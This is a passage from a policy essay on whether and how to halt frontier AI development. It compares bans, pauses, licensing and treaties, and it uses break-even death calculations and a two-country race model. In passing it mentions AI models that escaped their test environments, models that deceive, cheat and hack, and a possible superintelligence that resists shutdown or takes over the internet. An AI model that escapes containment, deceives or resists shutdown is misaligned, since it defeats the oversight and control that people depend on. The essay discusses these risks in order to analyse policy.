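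But freedom of inquiry is easiest to defend when inquiry means thinking, reading and arguing. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out in 1976 that modern scientists also act on the world in order to learn about it, and that their actions need the same justification as anyone else's. For example, a ferret infected with a more contagious flu is dangerous before anybody applies the experiment's results. Baltimore could sign the 1974 letter and still defend free inquiry without contradiction, because the letter was about experiments that might make people ill, not about what anyone was allowed to know.

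The harder cases are those in which the knowledge itself is dangerous. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The virus isn't known to harm people, but the method could help someone recreate smallpox. A recipe can be neutral and still be far more useful to a murderer than to a doctor, so the claim that knowledge is neutral is a poor answer to this danger. The claim works well against restrictions on broad fields, whose uses are too varied to predict.

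Scientists themselves called the halt in 1974 and chose the topics at Asilomar. Berg acknowledges that critics faulted them for leaving out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, but replies that those problems were still far off. The organisers of the 2025 meeting invited a wider group. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes 300 participants from 25 countries, including artists, ethicists and indigenous organisations, who split into five thematic groups. Including more kinds of people is fairer to those who bear the risk, but probably makes it harder to agree on one clear rule.

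### What carries over to AI

AI research doesn't fit the usual distinction between studying something and using it. The American policy on pathogens mostly leaves purely computational work alone, because a computer model of a virus can't infect anyone. In AI research, the computational work is itself the experiment, and it can have effects outside the test. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 affected real computer systems before anyone had released them. Developers therefore can't claim the full protection of free inquiry for training and testing such systems, although they can for publishing a theory of how minds work.

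Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that helped earlier halts. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and they need chips and data centres that are hard to hide. The warnings come from people doing the work, which Berg considered crucial to the public's trust in 1974. Existing models and narrow systems are also a partial substitute, since they could do much of what customers want, much as chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. But the comparison is limited because hardly anyone thinks mirror bacteria would do much good, while many developers expect superintelligence to cure diseases that narrower tools can't.

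Money is the biggest difference. Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle the disputes of 2004, partly because of "economic self-interest", and he was writing about an industry far smaller than AI. The NIH could enforce its rules because it funded the research. Private investors pay for AI, so withdrawing government funding would barely slow the companies. Employees with millions of dollars in shares would also have to give up much more than the biologists, who lost a few months of laboratory work. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, no leading company stopped.

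The other large gap is that AI developers have no test to show when a halt could end, whereas biologists can check whether immune cells react to a mirror protein. Companies asked to stop could therefore reasonably fear that they would never be allowed to start again.

AI developers also have less time than mirror biologists. The warning about mirror life came at least a decade before anyone could build it, when no company depended on it and no government wanted it as a weapon. Several companies are already trying to build superintelligence, and their governments regard it as a source of power. A voluntary promise like the one scientists made in 1974 would probably not survive those pressures, and a treaty without inspectors would encourage countries to cheat, as the Soviet Union did without being stopped.

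## Choosing between a ban, a pause and conditions

Voluntary promises probably can't halt AI development for long, so a lasting halt needs a law or treaty that defines exactly what is forbidden. By December 2026, legislators could choose among a bill, a public statement, a draft treaty, several licensing plans and a proposal from the companies.

### The proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the strictest American plan on 23 September 2026. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, nobody could deploy such a system without federal approval. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

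This ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already beats people at many mental tasks, so a prosecutor might argue that the first part of this definition covers models now on sale. The second part is much closer to what people fear, but somebody would have to invent a test for it. The ban has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it, even if researchers had solved the alignment problem.

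The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 also calls for a prohibition, but this would be a moratorium, because it would end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories, who included Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon and "AI godfathers" (Nolan, 2025), could probably agree because the statement is so short. It leaves open how many scientists must be convinced, who would ask them, and who would stop a company that went ahead anyway.

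The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is far more detailed. It would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many, so the treaty would forbid companies to repeat training runs they had already finished by 2025. The halt could last for decades. Governments might end it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. The drafters admit that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets.

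Licensing would let development continue, but only with permission. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

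A power to block models is weaker than a licensing requirement. Under licensing, a company has to show that its model is safe, as drug makers do for their drugs. If the government can only block models, it has to notice the danger and act in time, as the FDA had to with new drugs before 1962.

The companies' own plan is the mildest. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes three steps: (1) outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, (2) companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and (3) democratic governments would then try to reach agreement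 with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

At the end of the month, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

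Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If Amodei thinks 60 days is the right minimum, 14 days is presumably the longest he thinks Anthropic can wait while its competitors don't wait at all. That is a good argument for requiring the wait by law.

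### What the precautionary principle requires

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. Governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, but it doesn't settle much, because people still have to decide which measures are cost-effective. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, draws a similarly modest conclusion about AI. He doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run and infers a duty to be cautious in building more of it, but he doesn't ask anyone to abandon AI research.

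The strong form requires action. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to pursue the activity. For superintelligence, this would mean a halt until developers had shown it was safe.

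The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. If a government bans nuclear reactors because they might melt down, power companies may burn more coal, which also kills people. With AI, the principle forbids building superintelligence because it might kill everyone. But a halt might leave patients to die of diseases that AI could have cured, or let a dictatorship take the lead, so the principle forbids a halt too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers, and tend to notice new ones more than familiar ones.

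This is a convincing objection to using the principle for every risk, but less so to special caution about catastrophes, which Sunstein himself defends when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The same problem can still arise with catastrophes, because superintelligence might prevent another one, such as an engineered plague, and each option would then carry some chance of extinction.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to work out when it is reasonable to prepare for the worst case. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and three conditions John Rawls had set for using it. Gardiner added a fourth condition to exclude far-fetched fears.

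- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The probabilities for superintelligence are certainly unreliable, since forecasters who argued with each other for weeks still gave figures from 0.12% to 20%. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and Newport and Hubinger disagree about whether it is realistic. The models that escaped from their test environments in 2026 don't prove Hubinger right, but it is hard to call a danger far-fetched when so many specialists take it seriously.

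The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A permanent ban guarantees something like the present world, in which 170,000 people die every day, and someone with cancer cares a great deal about doing better than that. A pause of a few years would only postpone the gains, which many more people could accept. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a pause much better than a ban. They also limit how governments may carry out a pause, because one that could start a nuclear war would itself have an unacceptable worst case.

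### How many deaths a pause must prevent

Maximin ignores probabilities. Somebody who is willing to use rough ones can ask how much a pause would have to reduce the risk to make up for the deaths it allowed. At 170,000 deaths a day, five years comes to

170,000 × 365 × 5 ≈ 310 million deaths,

and 310 million is 3.8% of 8.2 billion. So if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a five-year pause breaks even in lives when it reduces the risk of extinction by 3.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 6.2%. If AI would have prevented only half of them, the pause needs to reduce the risk by 1.9 points. For a pause of *T* years and an AI that would prevent a fraction *f* of deaths, the general formula is

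required reduction = *f* × *T* × 365 × 170,000 / 8.2 billion.

*f* is unlikely to be close to 1. Even Amodei, who is about as hopeful as anyone, expects AI to cure *most* major diseases over the next five to ten years, which leaves accidents, wars and the remaining diseases. Under the draft treaty, people could also keep using existing AI and developing narrow medical systems, so *f* should cover only the deaths that those couldn't prevent.

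Whether a pause can reduce the risk enough depends on how large the initial risk is. The table gives the fraction of the remaining risk that safety research would have to remove each year for five years.

| Risk at the start | If AI would prevent every death | If AI would prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | 44% a year |
| 5% | 25% a year | 9% a year |
| 10% | 9% a year | 4% a year |
| 20% | 4% a year | 2% a year |

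If Hubinger's estimate is right, fairly ordinary progress would justify the pause. People who put the risk at 2% and expect AI to end all death can't justify it, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die because of the delay.

The calculation is also a problem for critics who rely on the typical expert's estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance, assuming rapid AI progress, of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If it killed exactly a tenth, the expected toll would be 41 million deaths. A five-year pause that removed the danger completely would then save lives overall only if AI would otherwise have prevented less than about 13% of the deaths in those years. The catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth, which would make the case for a pause stronger.

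Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for a pause, because most people who die are old. Suppose each person AI saved would live for another 15 years, while the average person alive has 40 years left. A pause would then lose about 4.7 billion years of life (310 million × 15), and extinction would lose 328 billion (8.2 billion × 40). The required reduction falls to 1.4 points, or 0.7 if AI would prevent only half the deaths. But if AI cured ageing, as in Bostrom's model, the old would gain as many years as the young, and the required reduction would rise to about 3.5 points if the starting risk is 10%.

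A short delay is justified even if it reduces the risk only slightly. If a 60-day wait held up every benefit of AI by 60 days, it would lead to up to 10 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. In all these figures, a death from disease counts the same as a death caused by AI, and future generations are left out. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save, or who counts people not yet born, should accept a pause that reduces the risk by less.

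### Surveillance and force

Enforcing a halt would harm some people too. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use, inspectors would have continuous access to data centres, and officials would question researchers. Governments could misuse all these powers, for instance to monitor a political opponent who ran a data centre.

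The drafters concede this, but think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They expect that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close. But people who think it will never be built would be accepting surveillance for what they see as no benefit.

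Restricting research seems especially illiberal, and the drafters say they are unhappy about it. But if more efficient training methods made home computers dangerous, governments would have to monitor those as well. They could instead question some thousands of specialists and leave everyone else alone. That is a real advantage, though the specialists' freedom to think about certain problems would depend on an official's list.

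Using force against a country outside the treaty raises harder questions. If such a country tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but they could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. The draft compares this with earlier interventions to stop the spread of weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building, and an attack on a data centre might be similar. It could kill technicians and people living nearby, and a country with nuclear weapons might retaliate.

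The moral argument for such an attack is that people may use proportionate force to stop somebody from imposing a deadly risk on others if nothing milder will work. A bystander may use force against Smith's Russian roulette player for the same reason. But the bystander can see the revolver, whereas a government would have to rely on intelligence reports about what a model might become. In addition, the United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A halt that depends on bombing data centres therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger than one that depends on fines and export controls.

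The break-even calculation should also include the risk of war. If enforcing the halt carried a 2% chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, that would add 40 million expected deaths. A five-year pause would then have to reduce the risk from AI by 4.3 percentage points instead of 3.8.

### Who would control the brakes

Slowing AI down may benefit the companies already ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. A pause on new models would protect the leaders even more if they could keep selling their old ones. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid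 for regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion, though his politics are opposite. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and wants regulation, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially not under the guidance of the company that is winning.

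A legislature can answer these objections to letting the leaders write the rules through the details of the law. It can exempt small developers, as the draft treaty does by not restricting training runs below 10²² operations. It can have a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. It can also leave states and courts able to act if the federal regulator becomes too friendly with the industry. Amodei wants states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he doesn't want compliance alone to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's idea of safe practice "woefully inadequate".

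The treaty is harder to fix in this way. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which the drafters want to keep small so that it can act quickly. Most of the world would have little influence over a body that could decide which research is legal, although it has even less over OpenAI.

### Countries that don't stop

If only careful countries stop, a less careful one may develop the technology first. The treaty's drafters estimate that an American pause could last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement could last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Amodei likewise writes that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

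He also thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. If democracies lead by only six months, they can't provide that time by themselves, so the benefit depends on China's cooperation. His September essay calls for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

Sceptics say China would never agree, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues test this with a model in which two countries each choose whether to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1. *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale, *W* is the winner's advantage (from 0 for none to 1 for winner takes all), and *L* is the country's chance of losing if both choose the same strategy. If its rival pauses,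 a country does better to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

where *B* measures how much speed a country gains by racing.

Suppose the two governments are evenly matched, the winner takes all and *B* is 1.5, as in one of the paper's main cases. By the formula, a government would then join its rival in a pause if it thought losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It would pause while its rival raced only if it thought losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two values, both governments want a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop.

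Inspections could remove that fear. In July 2026, a report co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would reveal everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wants outsiders to "check the AI company's homework" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

In the model, a joint pause is harder to reach when one country is well ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard joins a pause only when *C* is at least 3.6. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the chance to catch up, which is what Sacks and Amodei fear China would do.

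The model also generously assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, that nobody cheats halfway through, and that each country acts as a single rational player. In practice, a president facing an election might prefer a quick success. The outcome also depends on how dangerous leaders *think* AI is. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so his estimate of *C* may well be low. The model does show that a self-interested government could agree to stop. Whether China or the United States would do so in 2027 depends on their leaders' beliefs, which are inputs to the model.

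### Pauses that waste the time

When people first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the dangers of advanced AI with that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a lot from them.

Although this is a good reason to pause late, the treaty's drafters also have a good reason to pause early. Nobody can predict how large a model must be before it becomes dangerous, and once a company has trained a dangerous one, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the best time to learn from the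 models may be very close to the last safe time to stop.

A pause could also end in a sudden jump in capability. If factories kept making chips and the world's computing power doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as much available, and companies could make progress in a week that would otherwise have taken years. Raising the training limit gradually would prevent that. The pause must also allow safety research on existing models, because stopping that research would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.

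### Resilience instead of a halt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put the effort into reforming institutions instead, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

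Resilience means that when something goes wrong, the damage stays limited and people can recover. Spare hospital capacity and rapid vaccine production help against an engineered plague whether or not an AI designed it. Benthall made the same point about public health. A country can take such measures without China's agreement and without an estimate of the probability of extinction. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those few.

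The treaty's drafters reply that some attacks will be much cheaper than the defence against them, and that attackers may have the new tools first even where defenders can win in the end. A government might eventually secure every power station against AI hackers, but the period before it finished could be dangerous. Superintelligence might also find kinds of attack nobody has thought of.

Both sides seem right about different dangers. Resilience works very well against disasters that leave most people alive to make repairs, but poorly against an AI that can outwit the people running the defences. Governments can pursue resilience alongside a pause, but a pause can add less as defences improve. If better defences reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 3%, a five-year pause could no longer break even for anyone who expects AI to prevent every death.

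### What a defensible halt must specify

People can't judge a halt, or comply with it, unless they know what starts it, what it covers, who enforces it and what ends it. Current proposals differ a lot in how well they specify these terms.

| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Enforcer | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | The bill becomes law | Superintelligence | A federal department | None |
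| Sanders and Casar's pause | The bill becomes law | The most advanced AI | A federal department | Safety rules take effect |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | None; it should start now | Superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft treaty | Countries sign | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and related research | A coalition led by the United States and China | A long record of success in alignment, and controls on misuse |
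| Amodei's speed limit | A company finishes a new frontier model | Using it to improve the next one | A federal law | 60 to 90 days pass |

A trigger should be something outsiders can observe, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or evaluators finding that AI does most of the research on its own successor. If the trigger is "when AI becomes dangerous", companies will argue that the moment hasn't come. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Such an order would help with a single rogue model but would come too late for a superintelligence that could resist shutdown.

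A restriction should be as narrow as it can be while still addressing the danger. A rule about training runs or self-improving systems is easier to check than one about "superintelligence", and it leaves hospitals free to use the AI they have. The enforcer must be able to inspect what the rule covers and must not depend on the companies it regulates for money or staff. Its strongest penalties should be proportionate to the evidence of danger, which probably rules out military force for now.

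The condition for ending a pause is the hardest part to write. A pause that lasts "until it is safe" could amount to a ban that no legislature voted for, if no test can prove safety. A pause with a fixed end date may expire before researchers have learned anything. Legislators could name the tests that would justify resuming development and set a date by which they must review the results.

They would also have to decide whether the halt lapses or continues if they then fail to agree. If it lapses, developers can get their way by waiting for a deadlock, and if it continues, opponents of AI can do the same. For most technologies, letting the halt lapse would be fairer. But when the work could kill everyone, there is a good argument for requiring its supporters to win a vote before they resume, because that vote is probably the closest most of the people at risk will come to giving consent.
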